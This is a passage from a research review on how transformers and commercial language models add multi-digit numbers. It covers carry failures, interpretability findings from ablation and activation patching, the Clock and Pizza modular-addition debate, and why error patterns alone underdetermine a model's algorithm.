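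Misalignment is a second possible explanation. Bie and colleagues excluded misaligned answers from their independence test, but Raju and Netrapalli counted every wrong answer, as did Hou and colleagues. If misalignment becomes more common as sums get longer, overall accuracy could drop steeply while $p$ stays constant. Estimating $p$ separately for sums with 5, 10, 15 and 20 close carries would show which explanation is right.

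A real conflict would arise if the noise affected some sums much more than others. Mistakes would cluster in those sums, and first mistakes would come earlier than Bie and colleagues' curve predicts. The looser fits allow some clustering, but probably not much.

### Models released in 2026

The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested newer models on 44 combinations of task and number format, including arithmetic, comparing numbers and counting digits. Its "out of domain" numbers are longer than a range set by the benchmark, whether or not such numbers were rare in training.

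| Model | In-domain lengths | Out-of-domain lengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Long numbers clearly still caused trouble, but these scores combine many tasks and don't show how well the models add.

*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test of multiplication, reports better results. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their answers right when multiplying numbers with up to nine digits. In May 2025, no model had solved the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, but the answer key had a rounding error at the time, so a correct answer may have been marked wrong. Models could also have memorized this product, which is well known.

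Neither test repeats Bie and colleagues' design on newer models, so it is unclear whether close carries and misalignment still account for most addition errors.

### What the answers reveal about the network

A model that reasons before answering may have worked out the sum in text, so a mistake such as a lost carry might come from a slip at any step of that work or from the network's internal computation. Bie and colleagues asked for "just the answer", but this doesn't stop a model from reasoning in hidden text, and they don't state which reasoning settings they used.

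Models make characteristic errors when they write out their working. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that accuracy on explicit arithmetic procedures fell by about 43 percentage points, averaged across models, as the procedures grew from 5 steps to 95. Models rarely corrected themselves within a response. Accuracy can therefore drop steeply with length even when the prompt supplies the algorithm, so such a drop isn't evidence that a model lacks one.

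With more reasoning, Gemini 3 scored over 20 points higher out of domain but 6 points lower in domain. The same network thus produced two very different patterns of failure, and neither directly shows its internal method. The model may have done some working even at the minimal setting, where it used no hidden reasoning tokens but its visible answers averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 at the high setting.

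When a model uses a code tool, its answer to a long sum provides almost no evidence about its internal algorithm for addition. If Gemini 2.5 Pro runs a Python script, a correct 100-digit sum shows that it can write the script and copy the result. Researchers can disable tools, as Hou and colleagues did, but someone testing a consumer product may not be able to tell whether the model used one.

Results from commercial models are also hard to interpret because their training data are unknown. Bie and colleagues acknowledge that training aimed at arithmetic could probably fix the weaknesses they found. If a later model adds 100-digit numbers perfectly, outsiders can't tell whether it learned a procedure that extends to new lengths or was trained on sums of that length. Uneven accuracy across lengths might also reflect which lengths were common in training.

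Tests on random sums can also miss a flaw, even when a model uses neither reasoning nor tools. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote addition mechanisms directly into the weights of small Qwen models. In each of ten sessions, the resulting model correctly answered all 3,000 random test sums, 100 at each length up to 30 digits. But the agent reported that the mechanisms can carry across only a limited number of columns, so a run of five to eight neighbouring columns that each add up to 9 can make them fail.

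A test of that size has about a one-in-four chance of including a run of five such columns, and almost no chance of including a run of eight. Bie and colleagues' 10,000 sums would contain about four runs of five or more. Their audit therefore provides substantial evidence about ordinary close carries but very little about long carry chains.

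## Failures compared with mechanisms found inside the model

When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine the computation behind its answers and check whether the model makes the mistakes that this computation should produce. The comparison is most convincing if they find the mechanism first, use it to predict particular failures, and then look for those failures outside the training range. This order matters because researchers who already know the errors can easily fit an explanation to them.

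Most of this work uses two methods. In ablation, researchers switch off part of a network, or replace its output with an average, and see what the network can no longer do. In activation patching, they run the network on one sum, copy the activity of one part into a run on another sum, and see how the answer changes. The parts are usually attention heads or neurons. Neurons belong to the feed-forward block of each layer, which processes the information that attention has gathered at one token. A set of parts that together perform a task is called a circuit.

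### A one-layer adder that fails on long carries

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, worked out how a transformer with one layer and three attention heads adds five-digit numbers. The model writes the highest digit first and gathers the information for each digit just before writing it. To write the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, it uses one head to add the hundreds digits, 1 and 2. Another head determines whether the tens digits add up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9. The third head determines whether the units digits produce a carry.

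The feed-forward block combines the three results. There are 10 possible digits from the first head, three states from the second and two from the third, so a table with 60 entries covers every case. Quirke and Barez did not confirm experimentally that the block contains such a table. They did test the heads by ablation on sums without carries. Removing the head that adds the current digits raised the model's loss, a measure of its error, from 0.05 to 3.7. Removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

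The steps are nearly the same for every column, with small variations for the first and last digits. In the terms used here, this is a unified algorithm with a lookahead of two columns. It should get 147 + 255 right but fail when a carry crosses two or more columns. For 2,746 + 1,254, for example, we would expect it to answer 3,000 instead of 4,000.

Quirke and Barez report that they predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed it. The model had low loss on sums such as 45 + 55 = 100 and high loss on sums such as 445 + 555 = 1000. A second model, with a different random seed, training method and answer format, had the same weakness.

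*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, a follow-up to this work, reports 99% accuracy for the one-layer model. The procedure should achieve about that, since looking ahead two columns gives the right answer to roughly 98.7% of random five-digit sums. Looking ahead one column, and assuming no carry when that column's digits sum to 9, would give the right answer to about 83%.

The match is worse for individual answers. For 555 + 446 = 1001, Quirke and Barez's pseudocode gives 0001, because the carry never reaches the thousands. The follow-up reports the model's answer as 0901, which is what a lookahead of one column would produce. The analysis correctly identified the kind of sum the model gets wrong, but the two papers differ on how far the procedure propagates a carry. Comparing the pseudocode's output with a few hundred of the model's wrong answers, digit by digit, would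 settle that question.

### What it took to repair the fault

These failures occurred on sums of lengths seen in training, even though Quirke and Barez had added examples with long carries to the training data. They are therefore better evidence of a procedure with a fixed limit than of an ensemble of heuristics, which should have improved with the extra examples.

The follow-up reports several unsuccessful attempts to fix the problem. Adding more long carries to the training data made training faster but did not lower the loss. Using four or five heads in the single layer did not lower it either. The smallest network that did much better had two layers with three heads each. These results are better explained by a limit in the procedure than by a shortage of examples. They show only that training did not find a one-layer solution, so one layer may still be enough.

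The researchers searched the deeper models for the parts needed by the exact procedure introduced earlier, which resolves possible carries into definite ones. All 27 accurate models that could add contained these parts, although the division of work among heads varied. The researchers accepted only parts that fitted the procedure, so this agreement is less surprising than it sounds.

The ablation results are stronger evidence. In one five-digit model, the researchers kept 48 of 152 parts and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when the 48 parts were chosen at random. In four models, they also patched in the opposite value of a single carry, and only the digit that depended on that carry changed.

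These experiments also showed that ablating one component at a time can miss parts of the mechanism. Several heads can deliver the same carry, so removing any one of them may have almost no effect even though the group is essential.

The repaired models make too few mistakes for much comparison with their circuits, and their accuracy tests did not include longer operands.

### A carry circuit tested on six digits

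Kruthoff tested models beyond their training lengths. Kruthoff found the addition circuit in two-layer models that add three-digit numbers perfectly and produce all the digits of an answer at once. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates sums of 10 or more from smaller ones. In the second layer, an attention head moves this information one column to the left, and the final feed-forward block adds the carried 1.

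Ablation produced the errors that these roles imply. When only the tens column produced a carry, models without the final block got the hundreds digit right in 14% of sums. In the other 86%, the digit was one too small. Without the attention head, the models still added every necessary carry to the hundreds, but they also added a carry there in about half of the sums that had no carries.

Kruthoff then trained new models on three-digit sums with empty places in front and tested them on six-digit sums. The models got only 10–15% right. One model that Kruthoff examined closely reached about 20% accuracy halfway through training and then fell to 2%.

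At the halfway point, this model's attention already matched the correct digits in all six columns. In the three new columns, though, it separated sums of 10 or more from smaller sums less clearly, and the final block had no clear role in carrying. Parts of the circuit had therefore extended to the new columns, but some of the attention patterns there broke down later in training as accuracy fell. Kruthoff suggests that the weaker parts may have caused the failure, an explanation proposed only after the failure was observed.

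When Kruthoff added just 100 six-digit sums to about 150,000 three-digit ones, accuracy on six-digit sums rose to 93%. A hundred random sums contain only about two thirds of the possible digit pairs in a typical new column, so at most about a third of the test sums would contain only pairs the model had seen in those columns. A model that learned each new column from scratch would probably score far below 93%. Kruthoff's model probably reused much of what it knew about adding digits, so the high accuracy is good evidence for a procedure shared between columns.

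The circuit did change, though. The final block no longer had a clear role in adding the carried 1, and carrying was more spread out across the network. The extra sums also helped much less in models that generate one digit at a time, as language models do, where 500 six-digit examples raised accuracy to only 59% and made the model worse at three-digit sums.

### Neurons that follow narrow rules

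Pretrained language models are harder to analyse because they use the same network for addition and everything else. Nikankin and colleagues studied four of them, including Llama-3-8B, using problems such as 226 − 68. They patched in activity from unrelated problems, such as 21 + 17, to find the parts of the network that affected the answer. A few attention heads bring information about the operands and the operator to the last token, where feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the problems they tested.

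They then ranked the neurons in these blocks by their effect. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the performance. They plotted each of these neurons' activity across pairs of operands and checked which answers it made more likely. Some neurons responded when an operand or the answer fell within a certain range, and others responded to a remainder, for example whether the first operand was even.

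Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems that fit the rule, using a threshold of 0.6. They defined the types themselves after looking at the patterns, and they acknowledge that these categories may reflect human ways of thinking about numbers.

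To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers switched off every neuron of one type. Accuracy on problems that fitted that type's rule fell by an average of 29% from a baseline of 95%, and it usually fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further partly because several types of neuron contribute to each answer. In a second test, the researchers switched off neurons from all the types that applied to each problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, a far larger drop than switching off randomly chosen heuristic neurons caused.

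The rules therefore predict which problems the model will do worse on when researchers damage the network, but they explain the mistakes of an undamaged model less well. If an ensemble fails because it has too few rules for some problems, the problems it gets wrong should activate fewer rules. But when Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones, the problems with wrong answers had more matching neurons on average.

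The difference was that the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly lower when the model was wrong. This is almost bound to be true, because a model chooses the answer with the highest score. When it is wrong, the correct answer must have received too little support relative to some other answer. The finding helps locate the weakness in these neurons, but it doesn't predict which sums will fail or what the model will answer instead.

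The experiment also provides little evidence about failure outside the training range. Every operand and answer was a single token, which in Llama-3-8B means a number from 0 to 1,000. These numbers are common in text, and a model that writes the whole answer as one token never has to carry between tokens. An ensemble might still lack rules for longer or rarer numbers, but this experiment could not have detected that.

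### Rough size, last digits and separate digits

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes separate paths through the network for computing 36 + 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, and another finds the last digit. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* contrasts this combination of look-up tables and size estimates with the column procedures that small specialized models use.

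If the model computes the last digit exactly but only estimates the sum's rough size, as in the earlier worked example, a poor estimate should put its answer to 36 + 59 off by a multiple of ten, for example at 85 or 105. However, the analysis of 36 + 59 explains a correct answer. Testing the account against failures would require a large set of the model's wrong answers, preferably to sums of different sizes.

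Levy and Geva (2024) began *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* by testing Llama-3-8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight operands, about 80% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, they say language models are more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834.

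An exact last digit combined with a rough size could explain 823. It is a poor explanation for 633, which is 200 too small. Levy and Geva therefore suspected that the model stored each digit separately, and they trained probes to look for a representation in which the digits 0 to 9 lie around a circle. A digit $t$ corresponds to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right),$$

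so 9 is next to 0. With one circle for each digit, the probes correctly read about 91% of new numbers in Llama-3-8B and 92% in Mistral-7B. In most other bases, they read fewer than 20%. A single circle for the number's whole value worked less than 1% of the time.

The result for Llama-3 is notable because the model represents a number such as 375 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues had cautioned that such tokens might make column addition difficult, because it depends on separating a number into digits. Levy and Geva's probes show that information about the separate digits is available in the model, but not that the model uses it to add.

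To test whether the model used these circles, Levy and Geva gave it problems such as 375 + 0 and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the 7 should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar change to a representation of the number's overall size succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles affect the answer, but the model probably has other information about the number.

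The link to the original errors is weaker. If a model adds the digits correctly but gets a carry wrong by one, its answer is off by 10 or 100 and usually has one wrong digit. Sums of seven numbers involve large carries, so many errors of this kind are likely. The errors are therefore compatible with the model representing digits separately, but mistakes in carrying may have caused them. Since Levy and Geva chose their hypothesis after seeing the errors, it would be useful to derive a new prediction from the circles and test it on longer numbers.

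### Attention heads for different carry lengths

In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) connect a mechanism more closely to particular wrong answers. They studied three pretrained models with single-digit tokens to find which attention heads bring in a carry from one, two, three or four columns away. They compared sums that are identical except in the column that decides whether there is a carry, such as 13337 + 16663 = 30000 and 13337 + 16662 = 29999.

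When the carry came from the next column, patching a single head in Mistral-7B could change the probability of the correct digit by about 50 percentage points. Wang and colleagues then switched off the connection between the two most important heads and that column. The table gives accuracy on sums with this kind of carry.

| Model | Intact | Two carry heads blocked | Two random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
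| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 34.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 91.2% | 17.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 99.3% | 1.5% | 96.8% |

Most of the changed answers were what the model would write if it added the digits without the carry. The heads can therefore be used to predict both which sums will fail after ablation and which wrong digit will appear. Kruthoff had earlier identified two of the same heads in Zephyr, a further-trained version of Mistral-7B, by looking for heads that attend to matching digits. Two researchers found these two heads by different methods, so the selection method is less likely to have produced the result.

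The effect was much weaker for carries from further away. When the carry came from two columns away, the largest change from patching one head was about 2 percentage points. At four columns, Mistral-7B correctly answered 30% of the sums with a carry and 80% of those without one. These accuracies add up to 110%, slightly above the 100% expected from blind guessing. The total is 198% when the next column decides the carry. At four columns, the total is 118% for Gemma-7B and 92% for Llama-2-7B.

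The models have trouble with long carries because the heads pass little information about them to the digit being written. This doesn't show whether the procedure is one-column lookahead or a noisy estimate of the carry potential, because either could lead to poor performance on long carries.

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the fault. For each digit of a sum, an outside program worked out whether a carry would arrive and which column it started in. If there was a carry, the program made the relevant heads attend more strongly to that column. If not, it blocked the heads that bring in carries from the next column. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%.

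The increase shows that these heads can control the answer, and that poor handling of carries was the main obstacle in at least a third of 20-digit sums. It doesn't show that the model had computed the carries and failed to use them, because the program supplied that information. Many other errors came from misaligned operands, which the intervention did not address. At 60 digits, accuracy remained close to zero even with the intervention.

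### A new mechanism with a limited reach

Wang and colleagues controlled the training data more closely by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on sums whose carries travelled up to a chosen number of columns. They also included random sums of up to 80 digits, so the model was trained on far more long numbers than long carries.

When training included carries across up to ten columns, the model developed two new kinds of attention head. One seems to detect whether each pair of digits can produce or pass on a carry, and the other attends directly to the digit where the carry starts. Switching off the detecting head disrupted the other head's attention and cut accuracy from 99.7% to 55.4% on carries from four columns away, while accuracy on carries from the next column stayed at 100%. The new heads use a more general method than the pretrained models did, and they operate alongside the original heads.

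Accuracy still dropped sharply beyond the longest carry in training. At 12 columns, no head had a large effect on the answer. The mechanism and the model's accuracy therefore failed at about the same point. This is some of the best evidence here about failure outside training, because unfamiliar operand length can't easily explain the drop. But it is a correlation, and Wang and colleagues did not use the circuit to predict the limit before measuring it.

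The result also makes it harder to separate a fixed procedure from rules learned from examples. The new heads work on carries of many lengths, which looks like a general procedure, but the lengths they can handle depend on the carries in the training data. A model can apparently learn a method that is systematic within a range but has no clear way to extend beyond it.

### Heuristics, an algorithm or both?

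The small models provide good evidence for modular column procedures, in which different parts add digits, detect carries and apply them. The evidence from pretrained models is more mixed, partly because the same neurons can fit more than one description. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 5 follows a narrow rule about remainders, but it could also help represent the last digit. One that responds to numbers from 300 to 399 could represent a hundreds digit of 3. A column procedure needs parts that respond to particular digits, so finding many selective neurons does not rule out such a procedure.

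The two groups also studied different stages of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons in models that receive each operand as one token, so most of the arithmetic has to happen after attention brings the operands together. Wang and colleagues examined attention heads in models with single-digit tokens, where information about a carry has to move between positions. Llama-3 may rely more on narrow rules and Mistral more on column procedures because they tokenize numbers differently. But it is also possible that both models have narrow rules in their neurons and that only one group looked for them.

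There is a reasonable case that parallel partial procedures are themselves an algorithm. Suppose that one path produces an estimate $e$ of the sum $a+b$, and another finds the remainder after division by 10. The network then chooses the number $s$ closest to $e$ that satisfies

$$s \equiv a+b \pmod{10}.$$

The answer is correct whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. This method has definite steps, works on sums the model has never encountered and has a clear condition for failure. It is quite unlike school addition, but so are many good algorithms. School addition also relies on a table of memorized digit sums, so memorized rules alone can't distinguish a heuristic from an algorithm.

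The objection is that this defence could apply to almost anything. Looking up a sum in a table of a million also has definite steps, and a collection of irregular rules can be written as a program if the program is long enough. Predicting failures depends on whether a short description covers the model's behaviour. An estimate plus a last digit meets this standard for small numbers, but the estimate is too coarse for long ones. In the terms used here, the combination is not a unified algorithm, since it treats the last column differently from the rest.

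The rules in Llama-3-8B seem less orderly than this. Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons did not respond to all the problems that fitted their rule, and they could identify the rules only one type at a time. This supports their description of a heuristic ensemble for sums within a single token. The attention heads found by Wang and colleagues support a column procedure with a short reach for carries between tokens. Both descriptions could be true of one model, with narrow rules producing digits and attention heads determining which carries to include.

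### Predicting failures before they happen

The studies differ in how directly they connect a mechanism with errors:

| Study | Mechanism before failures? | Particular errors predicted? | Tested outside training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and Barez | Yes, by their account | Yes, on long carries | No |
| Kruthoff | Yes, for three digits | Only after ablation | Yes, at six digits |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Yes | Only after ablation | No |
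| Levy and Geva | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, pretrained models | No | Only after ablation | Uncertain |
| Wang and colleagues, fine-tuned model | No | Only after ablation | Yes, on longer carries |

None of these studies used a mechanism it had found to predict an intact model's errors and then confirmed those errors outside the training range. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this design, but none of its five tasks was addition. In the closest task, the model had to judge whether an item's price lay between two bounds, which requires two comparisons and no carrying.

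For each task, Huang and colleagues began with an account of how a model solves familiar examples. In the price task, the model has to check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. They located the activity that represents these intermediate results, then changed the input in ways that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. These changes lowered the model's accuracy, and the researchers aimed to predict which answers would be wrong.

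Their most successful method was a form of patching. They copied the activity representing an intermediate result from an unfamiliar question into runs on familiar questions that the model had answered correctly. If this reliably produced the model's answer to the unfamiliar question, they predicted that the answer was right. Otherwise, the model had probably not reached its answer through the usual mechanism, so they predicted a mistake.

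Huang and colleagues scored the predictions by how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. On unfamiliar inputs, the patching method scored an average of 13.84% higher than earlier methods, which relied on the model's confidence or on internal activity chosen without knowledge of the mechanism. This suggests that a mechanism found on familiar inputs can help predict failures on unfamiliar ones.

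Addition might be a good next test because researchers have already located some of the intermediate results. They could identify the activity that represents a carry in short sums, copy that activity from a 20-digit sum into a short one, and see whether the expected digit changes. This test should reveal sums where the usual carry mechanism fails. To predict the wrong answer itself, researchers would also need to know what the model does when a carry is missing, as Wang and colleagues do for carries from the next column.

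## How far an error pattern can identify an algorithm

Researchers without access to a model's weights have to infer its mechanism from its wrong answers. They most often report an accuracy curve, which plots the share of correct answers against operand length. Very different mechanisms can produce almost the same curve.

### Two mechanisms, one accuracy curve

Suppose that a model decides whether a column receives a carry by looking one column to the right, and treats a raw sum of 9 there as "no carry". If it adds every pair of digits correctly, it goes wrong only when a column with a raw sum of 9 receives a carry. That carry must have started in a column with a raw sum of at least 10, possibly passing through other 9s on the way. The answer is therefore wrong exactly when at least one column with a raw sum of 9 is immediately left of a column with a raw sum of at least 10. With random digits,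 each pair of neighbouring columns has a $0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.045$ chance of meeting this condition.

Let $f(n)$ be the chance that a sum with $n$ columns contains no such pair. An extra column on the left spoils a good sum only if it is a 9 and its neighbour is 10 or more. The neighbour then can't be a 9 itself, so the other $n-2$ columns only have to avoid bad pairs among themselves. This gives

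$$f(n) = f(n-1) - 0.045\,f(n-2), \qquad f(0) = f(1) = 1.$$

Now suppose that a second model looks as far as it needs to but makes random slips, getting each close carry wrong with probability $p$. Whether or not a carry arrives, 19 of the 100 digit pairs give a column sum of 9 or 10. Close carries therefore occur independently in 19% of columns, and the model's average accuracy is

$$(1 - 0.19\,p)^n.$$

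A slip rate of 23.6% makes the two curves meet at 20 digits:

| Digits per operand | One-column lookahead | Random slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| 8 | 71.4% | 69.3% |
| 12 | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| 20 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 40 | 15.2% | 16.0% |

The curves are close because both kinds of failure spoil roughly 4.5% of columns. At four digits, the 3.5-point gap is about the size of the sampling error in a test of 100 sums, the number Bie and colleagues used at each length. One-digit sums should separate the models more clearly, but a real model may have memorized those.

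The calculation assumes that all digits are random, including the first digit of each operand. Real operands don't start with 0, but correcting for this changes the figures by less than half a point. The calculation also assumes that neither model makes any other kind of mistake and that all close carries are equally difficult. A few extra mistakes by the lookahead model could easily hide the remaining gap.

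A slip rate of 23.6% is high, but the resemblance also holds at lower rates. A two-column lookahead fails only when two adjacent columns with raw sums of 9 are immediately left of a column with a raw sum of 10 or more. It gets 92% of 20-digit sums right, as does a model with a slip rate of about 2%.

Narrow faults can also produce a similar curve. A model that carries perfectly but has learned the wrong sum for four of the 100 digit pairs, such as 7 + 8, would get 85% of four-digit sums and 44% of 20-digit sums right. With five wrong pairs, it would get 81% and 36% right. The random-slips curve lies between these two curves at both lengths.

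### A small test that separates them

The wrong answers don't necessarily help identify the algorithm either. As with 2,746 + 1,254, a short lookahead and a lost carry can give the same wrong answer. In 247 + 356 = 603, both turn the 6 into a 5, giving 503. The two mechanisms differ in how often they make this mistake on particular kinds of sum.

The table below shows the expected share of wrong answers for five kinds of three-digit sum. Its last column uses Wen and colleagues' noisy estimate of the carry potential, with their fitted noise level of 0.05.

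| Tens column | Example | One-column lookahead | Random slips | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum of 9, with an incoming carry | 247 + 356 = 603 | 100% | 24% | 27% |
| Raw sum of 10, units sum of 3 | 241 + 362 = 603 | 0% | 24% | 27% |
| Raw sum of 10, units sum of 8 | 244 + 364 = 608 | 0% | 24% | 5% |
| Raw sum of 9, no incoming carry | 241 + 352 = 593 | 0% | 24% | 8% |
| Raw sum of 6 | 241 + 322 = 563 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

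The most useful comparison is between the two sums that equal 603. Both have a column sum of 10 in the tens and a carry potential of 1.03, but in one the tens digits reach 10 by themselves, while in the other they need a carry from the units. This difference affects only a model with a short lookahead. The sum 244 + 364 helps to separate random slips from a noisy estimate, because its carry potential is further from a whole number. The last row is a control, since a model that often gets 241 + 322 wrong must have some other problem.

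Suppose that a researcher tests ten sums like 247 + 356 and ten like 241 + 362, with different digits each time. The model gets none of the first ten right and nine of the others. To compare the explanations, the researcher calculates the likelihood of this result under each mechanism, meaning the probability that the mechanism would produce it. A pure lookahead could never get 241 + 362 wrong, so it needs some allowance for other mistakes, say a 2% chance of departing from its prediction on each sum. The likelihoods for this particular sequence of right and wrong answers are then

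$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = 0.02 \times 0.98^{19} \approx 0.014,$$

$$L_{\text{slips}} = 0.236^{11} \times 0.764^{9} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8}.$$

The result is about 1.2 million times as likely under the lookahead as under random slips. Part of this advantage comes from fixing the slip rate at 23.6%. But even with a slip rate of 55%, which fits these 20 answers best, the result is about 13,000 times as likely under the lookahead. If the model had instead got seven of the first ten and eight of the other ten right, the result would have been far more likely under random slips.

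Random sums are a much weaker test. If a model gets 17 of 20 random four-digit sums right, that result is almost equally likely under both hypotheses. If the model does use the lookahead, it would take about 660 such sums, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lookahead from accuracy alone, whereas two sums like 247 + 356 and two like 241 + 362 would typically be enough.

These odds compare only the mechanisms the researcher thought of. A model that has trouble whenever the units produce a carry would also fail on 247 + 356 and succeed on 241 + 362. The researcher could check for this with sums like 247 + 326, where the units carry but the tens don't, but other mechanisms will always remain possible.

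### The same answers from different algorithms

Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one explanation. A longer test rules out more candidates, but even a test of every possible sum would not solve the problem completely, because two algorithms can give the same answer to every question through different steps, as VanLehn's two ways of borrowing across zeros do.

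The best-known example in neural networks comes from modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. A clock does the same with 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The networks usually represented the numbers as points on a circle, but seemed to combine them in two ways.

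The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two points. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to.

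Both algorithms give a score to every candidate answer $c$ and choose the highest. With $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ a whole number that sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It doesn't depend on $c$, so it scales all the scores equally and doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero. On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1, but the factor is 0.97 for the first pair and only 0.26 for the second. It is zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs are still harder.

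Correct answers are therefore weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses, but its scores can be stronger evidence. In one network, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. After Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. In a second network, which could adjust its attention, the score depended much less on the difference.

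Damaging the networks also revealed a difference that was not visible when they were intact. With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 33% of answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the inputs. With three circles it reached 91%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. The network had combined several imperfect copies of the algorithm, which compensated for each other's errors.

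For ordinary addition, this suggests recording a model's answers along with its probabilities for each digit, if the developer makes those probabilities available. A model that gets both 603 sums right might still assign a much lower probability to one of the correct answers.

### Disagreement about what the networks learned

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later questioned whether the networks had learned two different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they describe the Clock and the Pizza as implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each group of neurons narrows the answer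 down to a set of candidates in a similar but less exact way, and the network outputs the candidate on which the groups agree.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the neurons' inputs. The supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped arrangement of points as the Pizza network. The two designs were similarly alike across hundreds of newly trained networks. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

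The measured differences in the networks' scores still need an explanation, so the dispute is partly about how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to a search program that can store its data in more than one way. The difference would matter to someone repairing the program, but it might not matter to someone who only wants to know which problems the program can solve.

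The challenge makes the Clock and the Pizza a weaker example of what training produces. The answers still underdetermine the algorithm, because the two formulas would usually choose the same answers even if no network ever learned the Clock. Access to the weights may not settle the question either, since researchers who could inspect every number in these small networks still disagreed about how the networks worked.

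The same choice of level affects the two accounts of ordinary addition, because a selective neuron can also be part of a column procedure. A claim that a model "uses column addition" is easier to test if it specifies which steps the model must share with the school method.

### When errors did track the mechanism

In other work, errors outside the training range were a good guide to the mechanism. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through a series of reshuffles. The training sequences had 100 steps, and the models had to give the order after each one. Using probes and activation patching, the researchers found evidence of two mechanisms.

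Some models used what the researchers call an associative algorithm. They combined neighbouring reshuffles into pairs, then the pairs into groups of four, and so on. Each round doubles the number of steps covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 steps. Other models first computed the parity of the current order, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach it. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, and the models used a similar combining process to choose among the rest.

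Both kinds of model learned the training lengths almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell steeply on longer sequences. Li and colleagues measured the lengths at which accuracy fell below 98% for the complete order and for its parity alone. These lengths were the same in the associative models, but in the models that computed parity separately, parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the complete order did. The associative models also tended to generalize better overall.

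The connection was close enough that the researchers later classified models from these curves alone, after 10,000 training steps. When they first trained pretrained Pythia models to predict parity, the models consistently switched from the associative mechanism to the other one. As with the seed differences for addition, the order of the training examples alone could determine which mechanism a model learned.

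This is encouraging for inferring mechanisms from errors, but the researchers had two advantages that most tests of addition lack. They had already looked inside similar models and found two recurring mechanisms, so they knew what each curve meant. They also scored part of the answer separately. If they had measured only accuracy on the complete order, they would have seen two steep declines at somewhat different lengths.

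Li and colleagues describe their expected patterns as "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence for each algorithm. A third mechanism that tracked parity separately could produce the same curves. In the parity models, the second stage appeared fragile and may have relied partly on heuristics or memorization, so even a correct classification leaves much of the mechanism unknown.

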